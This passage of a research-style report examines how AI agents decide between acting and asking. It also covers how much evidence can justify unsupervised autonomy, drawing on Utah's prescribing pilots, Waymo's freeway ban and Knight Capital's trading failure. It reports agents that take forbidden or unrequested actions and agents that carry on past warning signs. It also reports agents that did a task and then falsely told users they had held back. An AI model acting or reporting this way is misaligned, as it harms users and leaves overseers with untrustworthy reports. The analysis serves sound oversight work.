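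| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.7 | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The five models that responded most to irreversibility asked 59% to 82% as often when acting as when judging. For the other five, the figure was 4% to 29%. The first five are all GPT-5.6 or Claude models, so the pattern may come from how two companies train their models. These figures suggest that the gap between judging and acting varies greatly among models.

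An agent that asks less often isn't necessarily less safe. When acting, the models didn't see the proposed action and had to choose their own. An agent that moves a file to the Trash has less reason to ask than one about to delete it. The answer format also changed, and the task no longer mentioned permission. Pochampally says the experiment can't identify which difference caused the drop in asking.

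The judgements also depend on how the question is asked. Equivalent versions changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Of the 24 pairs meant to isolate stakes or reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Three computer science students supplied the human answers and often disagreed with one another. Agreeing with them is weak evidence of caution, because a simple keyword rule matched their majority answers more often than eight of the ten models did. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, and its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

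### Why the two studies seem to clash

The obvious explanation is that models act less carefully than they judge. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen inside a model. They studied three open-weight models in 60 scenarios where the tools allowed an action but the stated policy forbade it. Gemma 3 correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it in all 60 scenarios. Mistral Small did so in 35 and Qwen3 in 16.

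The researchers first tested whether the models lose information about an action's safety between judging and acting. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe actions using a model's internal activity while it judged them. The classifier still worked fairly well on activity recorded while the model chose an action, so the information was still there.

Chen and colleagues then altered the internal activity directly. One change strongly pushed the model's judgement towards "block", but it shifted the model's preferred action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as a change designed to alter the action itself. An agent can therefore recognise a danger without that recognition much affecting what it does. However, the models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers scored preferences among listed actions instead of letting the models act.

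If the difference between judging and acting fully explained the clash, agents that act should ignore irreversibility. The evidence is mixed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in simulated environments. Half of the tasks contained a reason to stop, such as contradictory instructions. The agents refused or asked for clarification in 63.0% of cases when the task would change something and in 62.0% when it only required a report. The similar rates support the explanation, but many changes are reversible, so the comparison doesn't isolate irreversibility.

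At least some agents take reversibility into account when they act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents ambiguous requests to change a record, and in one version added a tool that could undo the change. Agents that had held back when the change was permanent acted more often when they could undo it. However, of the 12 agents that acted despite a sign that another record also matched, 11 told the user about the ambiguity in no more than half of those runs, and a user who doesn't know about a mistake has no reason to undo it.

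The difference between judging an action and carrying it out therefore probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies, but two other differences matter too. Pochampally varied a property of the action, such as whether it deleted something permanently, while Ji and colleagues varied how the instruction described the surrounding system. The studies also used different models. Ji and colleagues tested small or inexpensive ones, and in Pochampally's results the response to irreversibility varied almost fourfold between models. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same models reversible and irreversible versions of the same scenarios, and have them judge the action in one condition and carry it out in another.

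### Stopping too late

An agent that decides to stop must also do so before it causes damage. AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one the agent should complete and one it should not. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those they should not.

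If the refund agent stopped 59% of its wrong batches, matching that average, the expected loss would fall from 1,002 dollars to about 410 dollars per batch. That rate is between those of the two reviewers in the refund example, who caught 14% and 80% of wrong batches. Real mistakes might be harder for the agent to catch, because an agent can discover every reason for stopping in the benchmark, but one that has confused an item price with an order total would not notice the error.

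The agents often had the information they needed and carried on anyway. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

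In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it did the task anyway and then told the user it had held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten such runs when the task involved changing something. A user who is told this may not look for damage until it is too late to reverse it. Companies should check the record of tool calls, because the agent's final message may be wrong about whether it acted.

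Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, and a language model helped score the answers. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. The benchmark predates the strongest models of December 2026, so its scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

### What newer models notice

Zhao and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two reservations match. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second reservation. They also ran the same test on 36 earlier agents. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking which record the user meant.

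| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

The newer models did much better than the older ones when the search result itself indicated a problem. When the result gave only a count, they always opened the second record and never acted. They did poorly when the warning was in the tool's description, and when there was no warning they almost always acted.

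That last failure is hardly the model's fault, as Zhao and colleagues show with a simple bound. Let P₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and P₂ the same probability when two match. If everything the agent is allowed to look up gives the same results in both cases, then

P₁ = P₂

If the results differ slightly, P₁ and P₂ can differ by at most the total variation distance between the results, which measures how well anyone could tell the two cases apart. A more cautious model or a stricter prompt lowers both probabilities.

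Suppose two of the shop's customers share a name and postcode, and the refund agent's search returns only the first. A general warning to be careful could halve the refunds to the wrong customer, but it would also halve the correct ones. The agent could ask every customer for a street address, but this would burden thousands who have no namesake.

Zhao and colleagues tested this case by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode to simulated retail tasks. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two newer models still did so in about one in five. They then changed the search so that, when two customers matched, it returned an account only after the user supplied the right street. With users who knew their street and told the truth, agents could no longer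 reach the wrong account. The agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

Newer models can also miss an irreversible consequence that they are able to work out. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) put five models in 60 small fictional worlds where they could travel back in time once. Whatever they had read before the trip stayed true, so reading the wrong record could make success impossible. In one world, a dance troupe has probably left a costume behind. The agent can go back and load it onto the van, unless it has already looked at a photo showing that the costume stayed in the hall.

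Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the best possible strategy. Sonnet, Luna and Haiku understood the rule that reading a harmful record blocks a change, because after reading one they almost always gave up the change or attempted it while saying that it would fail. However, they didn't apply the rule before reading. The test's time-travel setting is far from office work, but it isolates this mistake well, since all three models played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences.

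### What explicit targets and rules repair

Naming the target is the simplest remedy for vague instructions. In UnderSpecBench, it raised the share of runs that succeeded safely from 8.6% to 67.9%, counting only runs in which the agent acted. In most of the remaining violations, the agent acted on the right object but did too much to it. Naming the target does little to prevent such violations on shared live controls, where even a small edit can affect other services. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a person involved in changes to deployment, traffic and capacity.

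Stating what the agent may do also helps, though estimates of the benefit vary widely. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some live passwords. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went beyond the request in none of 76 hand-picked scenarios when the prompt stated the authorised scope, and in 17.1% when it didn't. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied the wording, files and other details, removing it raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

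The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average across the three models that Qu and colleagues compared, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.5% of cases across 20 combinations of agent and model, but it searched for ordinary tasks likely to provoke overstepping, so the figure is probably higher than in everyday use.

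In DelegationBench, three models that were given explicit written rules about when to ask followed them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points in simulated retail tasks where they could use tools. Pochampally concludes that the earlier failures didn't come from a general inability to follow rules. But these tests were easier than much real work because the rule and the relevant facts settled the answer.

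The position of a reminder can matter as much as its content. In Zhang's test, adding one sentence below the list of records, warning that reading can make some changes impossible, prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Attaching the same warning to every record cut harmful reads to between 1% and 6%. Naming what each record would block added no clear benefit. Zhang suggests that warnings about real tools might also work better in each tool's description than in the general instructions, but hasn't tested this. Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since the newer models often missed a limit stated in the tool's description and followed one in the search result.

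An external verdict may also affect a model's choice of action more than its own judgement does. Chen and colleagues found that adding the word "block" to the prompt strongly changed which action a model preferred, while altering its internal judgement had little effect. This gives companies a reason to run a separate check and return the verdict to the agent, though a gate that stops the action works regardless of how the agent responds.

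*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) compares two ways to stop agents from undoing correct work when a user falsely says it is wrong. A written rule requiring new evidence before the agent undid anything reduced unnecessary corrections by about 69%. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced them by about 72%. Agents falsely admitted error more often with the gate than with the rule, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to protect the work. The two methods performed similarly on average, but a gate is easier to test.

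Agents also choose unsafe actions less often when they have a safe option. *AURA-Eval* includes pairs of scenarios with the same goal, where only one offers a safe way to achieve it. Leading models chose an unsafe action in 27% to 40% of cases without a safe option, compared with 5% to 7% of cases with one. A company can often supply a safe option, for example by letting the agent quarantine a file instead of deleting it.

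None of this helps when an agent doesn't know that its action will break a rule. Before the September 2026 deletion, the developer had told Claude Code to leave the original files alone, so a clearer instruction would probably not have saved them.

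## How much evidence could justify letting an agent act alone?

Reviewers miss many dangerous actions, and agents don't reliably stop themselves. A company may still argue that its agent has made so few mistakes, in tests or under supervision, that it can now work alone. The strength of that argument depends on how many cases the company has observed and how closely they resemble the agent's future work.

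### Why a high success rate says little

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own errors, which improves these odds, but an early error can also cause errors in every later step.

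An average success rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent that misnames one file in 100 and an agent that deletes one database in 100 both succeed 99% of the time.

### What a clean record proves

A record without failures is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of no failures in n trials to 5% and solving for the failure rate gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n when n is large. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but n trials without a failure are not enough to show that.

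The table applies the rule to the online shop from the earlier examples, whose refund agent pays one batch a day.

| Batches without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About three months |
| 500 | 0.6% | 16 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |

A single failure raises the number of batches needed for the last row from about 30,000 to about 47,000. By the same rule, a continuously running system would need about 34 years without a dangerous failure to show that it meets even the lowest industrial integrity level.

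A company can reduce the evidence it needs by reducing the harm a mistake can do. If a wrong batch costs L and the company will accept an expected loss of R per batch, it needs about 3L/R clean batches. With the earlier loss of 50,100 dollars per wrong batch and an acceptable loss of 50 dollars, that is about 3,000 batches. If enforced limits cut the loss per wrong batch to 500 dollars, 30 are enough. A record of safe use can therefore justify autonomy quite quickly where mistakes cause small losses, but hardly ever where one mistake could ruin the company.

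The rule also assumes that the trials are representative. Suppose one return in 1,000 involves a gift card, and the agent always mishandles these. It would still have about a 61% chance of completing 500 randomly chosen returns without a failure. Testing the dangerous case directly is much more efficient, though the shop can only do this for dangers it has thought of. If gift cards instead appeared in 1% of returns, 300 clean tests with gift cards would show that the agent mishandles at most 1% of them, or 1 in 10,000 returns overall. It would take 30,000 clean random trials to show the same thing.

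### Shared mistakes and new versions

The shop's agent handled 4,000 refunds in one weekend, and at that rate it would handle 30,000 in about eight weekends. Those refunds would count as 30,000 tests only if each were independent of the others. If one misunderstanding can affect every refund in a weekend, eight clean weekends amount to only eight tests, and the agent could still go wrong on about 30% of weekends.

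Most records fall between these extremes. Statisticians correct for the overlap by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 20 weekends of 4,000 refunds and a correlation of only 0.01, the 80,000 refunds are worth about 2,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.15%, 41 times higher than a simple count would suggest.

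The record from one version of the model may not apply to the next. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the shop sees about 60 batches from each version, too few to rule out a 5% failure rate. The new version may be better on average and still fail on orders that the old one handled well. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can have the same effect.

The shop could recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on 30,000 past returns, with payments switched off, and comparing its refunds with the correct amounts. This takes hours instead of years, but it can't show how customers would respond to the new version's questions.

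Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because companies move databases, update tools and revise the documents that agents use. These changes may make an agent less reliable even if nobody changes the agent itself.

### What repeated tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues measured several kinds of reliability separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

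Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after each task, and had a language model judge which rules the agent had broken and how badly.

| Score | What it measures | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Little |
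| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after rewording, tool failures or format changes | Most models already coped well with failures and format changes; rewording still caused problems, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Calibration, part of predictability | Whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination, part of predictability | Whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong | Improvement on τ-bench, but none to speak of on GAIA |
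| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, and most of the gain came from τ-bench. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

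Consistency matters because two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to manage. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task. If each attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the first has a 60% chance of succeeding every time, and the second only 8%. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on each task, so the first agent gets 1 and the second 0.04. A company can find the tasks the first agent fails and give them to someone else.

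Discrimination matters for a company that wants to hand over only part of the work. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every refund and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a clerk choose which refunds to check. An agent with good discrimination could handle the half of refunds it was most confident about and send the rest to the clerk, even if its percentages were wrong. Because progress on discrimination has been uneven, the improvement in calibration might make partial autonomy look closer than it is.

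Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate, hard requirement rather than including it in the overall average, because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where the worst violations count as 1 and the mildest as 0.25. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm on 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85.

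The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, so a company should look at frequency and severity separately. The benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare disasters. Five clean runs of 26 airline tasks would give 130 trials, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the disaster rate. But repeated runs of the same task are closely related, so the true bound could be as high as 11%.

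Rabanser and colleagues point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so this kind of testing is still needed. They accept that a model that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, which is why some expect better models to make the testing unnecessary. They used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, so results might differ with other software. They also reduced randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

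### How Utah lets an agent start prescribing

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more freedom in steps, as evidence about it accumulates. Utah uses this approach for agents that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule for one company's product while the office collects evidence. The office's guiding principle is to require more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm or would be harder to undo, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

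One such product, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne. It chooses from approved skin treatments using photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne, minors, or anyone who is pregnant. The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), permits only the activities in Nolla's proposal, for 12 months.

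Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the agent's work in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's description of pilots of this type differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription, for up to 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
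| 2 | The agent prescribes alone for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | The agent prescribes alone, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions every month, and every reported harm or disagreement |

The state's description is probably the better guide to what the state requires. Under that description, moving to the second stage also depends on results as well as patient numbers. Physicians must have agreed with the agent in at least 95% of cases, and the agent must have missed no "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a person.

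If the agent treated 100 patients without harming any, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its rate of harm at 3%. After 500 patients without harm, the bound would be 0.6%. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is a few days of irritated skin, but 500 patients don't provide much evidence about rare and serious reactions. If one patient in 10,000 had such a reaction, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing it among the first 500.

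The other two criteria are also weaker than they sound. With 97 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be 7.6%. A test of 100 cases would show statistically that agreement was at least 95% only if the agent disagreed with the physicians no more than once. If 5% of patients should trigger a hard stop, 100 patients provide only five tests of whether the agent stops. An agent that missed 45% of hard stops would still catch all five about one time in 20. The state asks for hundreds of cases, which helps. Engineers can also test simple rules, such as the age limit, thoroughly with invented patients. Recognising severe acne in a photograph is harder to test this way, because it depends on the model's judgement.

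Agreement is an imperfect measure of correctness. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its agent's recommendations, but a physician who sees the recommendation first may go along with it. Physicians also disagree with one another, so the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. A 4% disagreement rate would be unremarkable if two physicians differed on 5% of cases, but worrying if they differed on 1%.

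Utah has set different thresholds for agents that only renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion Health's agent needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, with a physician reviewing each one beforehand. It then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Another company, Doctronic, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance. This change is sensible because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets would be little evidence of how well an agent renews antidepressants.

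Some harms take longer to appear than these stages allow. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, partly because patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. An agent could agree with its reviewers every time and still contribute to this harm if the reviewers also approve each renewal without asking whether the patient still needs the drug. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch the state had received no reports of serious incidents, and a practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office considered it too early for firm conclusions.

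Replacing approval with later review also changes what physicians can achieve. A physician who looks at yesterday's acne prescriptions can phone a patient and stop the wrong cream after one day, which limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. A monthly sample mainly provides information about the agent's errors. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them wrong, and physicians check 100 at random. Even if they recognise every error they see, the sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten.

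Utah may write this distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from 24 November 2026. Under the draft, checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Companies would need a temporary agreement with the state to run clinical AI without such review, and whoever controlled the system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. The draft calls a system assistive only if it takes no clinical action without a clinician's decision, so Nolla's agent would no longer count as assistive at the second stage, however carefully physicians check its work afterwards.

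### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record than any prescribing agent. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If some kind of failure had never occurred in 270 million representative miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its rate of about one per 90 million miles.

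On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. For the second time that year, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its cars kept running on city streets.

The ban and the crash record are compatible, because the record averages over everything the cars did. If one mile in 100,000 passes a freeway construction closure, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 such miles. Even with no failures on those miles, the upper bound on the failure rate there would be one per 900 miles. The crash figures also don't count a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone. Several cars made the same kind of mistake, as we would expect if they run similar software. Millions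 of miles driven by a fleet are therefore not equivalent to the same miles driven by thousands of different people.

A reasonable argument against the ban is that sending passengers back to human drivers could injure more people than it protects, if the cars also have fewer injury crashes on freeways. To judge that argument, California would need the crash record for freeways alone and an estimate of how badly a car in a closed lane could hurt the people working there.

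The ban does show how to withdraw only some autonomy. California barred the cars from freeways but still allowed them on the city streets where they had not shown this problem. A company can do the same with an agent if it records results separately for each kind of work. The shop could stop its agent from refunding gift cards after one failure and let it continue with ordinary returns. With only combined results, the shop would have to choose between stopping all the agent's work and ignoring the failure.

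### When to return to closer review

Utah requires companies in these pilots to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Any of these events pauses the agent's independent prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A single failure can justify the pause because it may have a cause that will produce it again, and until someone finds that cause, nobody knows how many patients it could affect. This holds even though one failure in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

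A company that lets an agent work alone should decide beforehand what will bring the reviewers back. The shop could use these triggers:

- The agent makes one severe error or misses one hard stop.
- Anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions.
- The work moves outside the tested conditions, for instance because of a new type of product or an unusually large sale.
- Errors in the weekly sample exceed a set number.
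- The evidence stops arriving, because an audit fails to run or reviewers fall behind with the sample.

The error limit in the fourth trigger has to balance false alarms against missed increases in the error rate. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 1% in small refunds and checks 200 of them every week, so it expects about two errors a week. If it brings back full review whenever it finds six or more, it will have a false alarm less than once a year on average, and it will detect a rise to 4% in about 81% of the weeks in which the rise persists. A limit of three errors would catch smaller increases but cause a false alarm in about one week in three.

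Companies also have an interest in not finding these problems. The Utah office counts an agent handing a case to a person as a success, and it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing if its agent hands over fewer cases. It also checks the key figures in companies' monthly reports. Within a company, someone outside the team that runs the agent could check the sample and decide whether to bring back full review.

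Before the agent works alone again, the company should find the cause of the failure, fix it and test the fix on similar cases. If the fix changes the model or its instructions, much of the earlier record no longer applies, so the company also has to repeat the wider tests.

Full review also requires enough reviewers. Suppose that an acne agent is prescribing alone for 2,000 patients a month when a severe reaction occurs. If two physicians must then spend three minutes each on every prescription, review will take 200 hours a month. A company that has laid off its reviewers will have to keep patients waiting, and will be tempted to decide that the reaction was not severe. It should limit the agent's volume to what its staff could take over at short notice, or arrange in advance for other clinicians to treat the patients.

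## Can a reviewer's judgement be written down in advance?

A company that no longer approves an agent's actions one by one has to decide in advance what a reviewer would have allowed, refused or questioned. Stockbrokers already have to do this because their computers send orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

### The rule for orders that nobody approves

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must:

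- set credit and capital limits in advance, and reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past them;
- reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate other orders;
- let only people it has approved use its trading systems;
- make sure that the staff who monitor trading get immediate reports of completed trades;
- keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control;
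- review all the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

The rule requires each broker to choose limits that suit its business and to keep a written description of its controls. It does not list permitted trades or give any figures.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of US share trading in 2012. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm failed on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

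The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for it. The code was for SMARS, a router that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code replaced Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and did not retest the function.

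The failure then developed in four steps:

1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
2. From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30.
3. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders.
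4. While the system went on trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. Its trades also affected other investors by moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading.

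Knight had several safeguards, but each had a gap.

| What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | A link between the limit and the software that sent the orders |
| A screen that showed positions after each trade | Automatic alerts, and the limits themselves, which staff had to know. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy |
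| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | Cover for orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 |
| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Written procedures for installing code in other parts of the firm | The same for SMARS, including a check by a second technician |
| A technology team that could look for the fault | Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system |

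The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit to its order software, trading would have stopped within about a second, even if nobody had foreseen a missed server or a reused flag. This is the best argument for written limits, because a limit on the result can work whatever the cause.

Knight also shows that a company can have written rules and still be at risk. In its compliance review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send wrong orders. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight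 paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Where the agencies would keep AI out

A wrong command in a power station or a water treatment plant can kill people, not just lose money as a wrong trade does. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries discuss the systems that control such plants in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because the models can invent plausible but false data.

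The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If operators do use AI, they should plan how to run the plant without it:

- They set thresholds below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
- They record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup.
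- They add the AI's possible failures to their emergency procedures.
- They log its decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.
- They train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, and to keep their manual skills.

This voluntary guidance is stricter about safety decisions than the market access rule, which lets software trade freely within limits. A broker can cap its losses at an amount it can afford, but no cap makes a fatal error acceptable, so the difference makes sense.

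### An operating specification for the refund agent

The online shop's losses are more like a broker's than a power station's, so it can use limits. The rest of its rules can be modelled on the contract that Bilal and colleagues propose for network agents. They add that writing the contract down does not enforce it, so software outside the agent has to apply as many of the rules as possible.

The table gives a specification the shop could use. Its last column shows what a reviewer would have supplied and an unattended agent would otherwise lack.

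| Item | What the shop writes | What a reviewer would have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repay customers the price of goods they have returned. Closing cases quickly is not a goal | Knowledge of what a refund is for |
| Data assumptions | The warehouse has scanned the item, the price record is less than a day old, and the request comes from the returns system. Otherwise the agent does not pay | Doubt about a figure that looks wrong |
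| Permitted actions | Read orders and returns, refund the price paid for the item to the original card, and send one of three standard messages. Software refuses everything else | Refusal of an odd way of doing the job |
| Forbidden targets | Staff accounts, gift cards, disputed orders, orders more than 60 days old, and the agent's own limits and logs | Recognition of the wrong target |
| Limits | 100 dollars per customer per week, 200 refunds per batch and 20,000 dollars per day. Money leaves on the next working day | A sense of scale |
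| Conditions for stopping | The average refund in a batch exceeds 45 dollars, refunds outnumber scanned returns, two customers report a wrong amount on one day, or a check returns no result | A sense that something is wrong, and the authority to stop |
| Person notified | The manager on duty, by phone, who responds within 30 minutes, and then a deputy. Payments stay stopped until one of them acts | Someone present |
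| Recovery steps | Cancel held payments, list the affected customers, and warn them before reclaiming money. Clerks issue refunds by hand in the meantime | Knowledge of how to put things right |
| Logs | The data used, the amount, the version of the rules and the result, in a place the agent cannot edit | Memory of the decision and its reasons |
| Accountable owner | The head of payments, by name, who approves the limits and every restart | Someone who answers for the result |
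| New review | After a change of model, tools, returns policy or product range, before any sale likely to double returns, after a severe error, and otherwise every six months | Awareness that circumstances have changed |

Several of these entries follow advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners, who recommend writing explicit "do-not-do" rules, preventing agents from writing to logs, and defining in policy who owns the risk. They also describe an attacker who takes over a scheduling component and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's agent therefore accepts requests only from the returns system.

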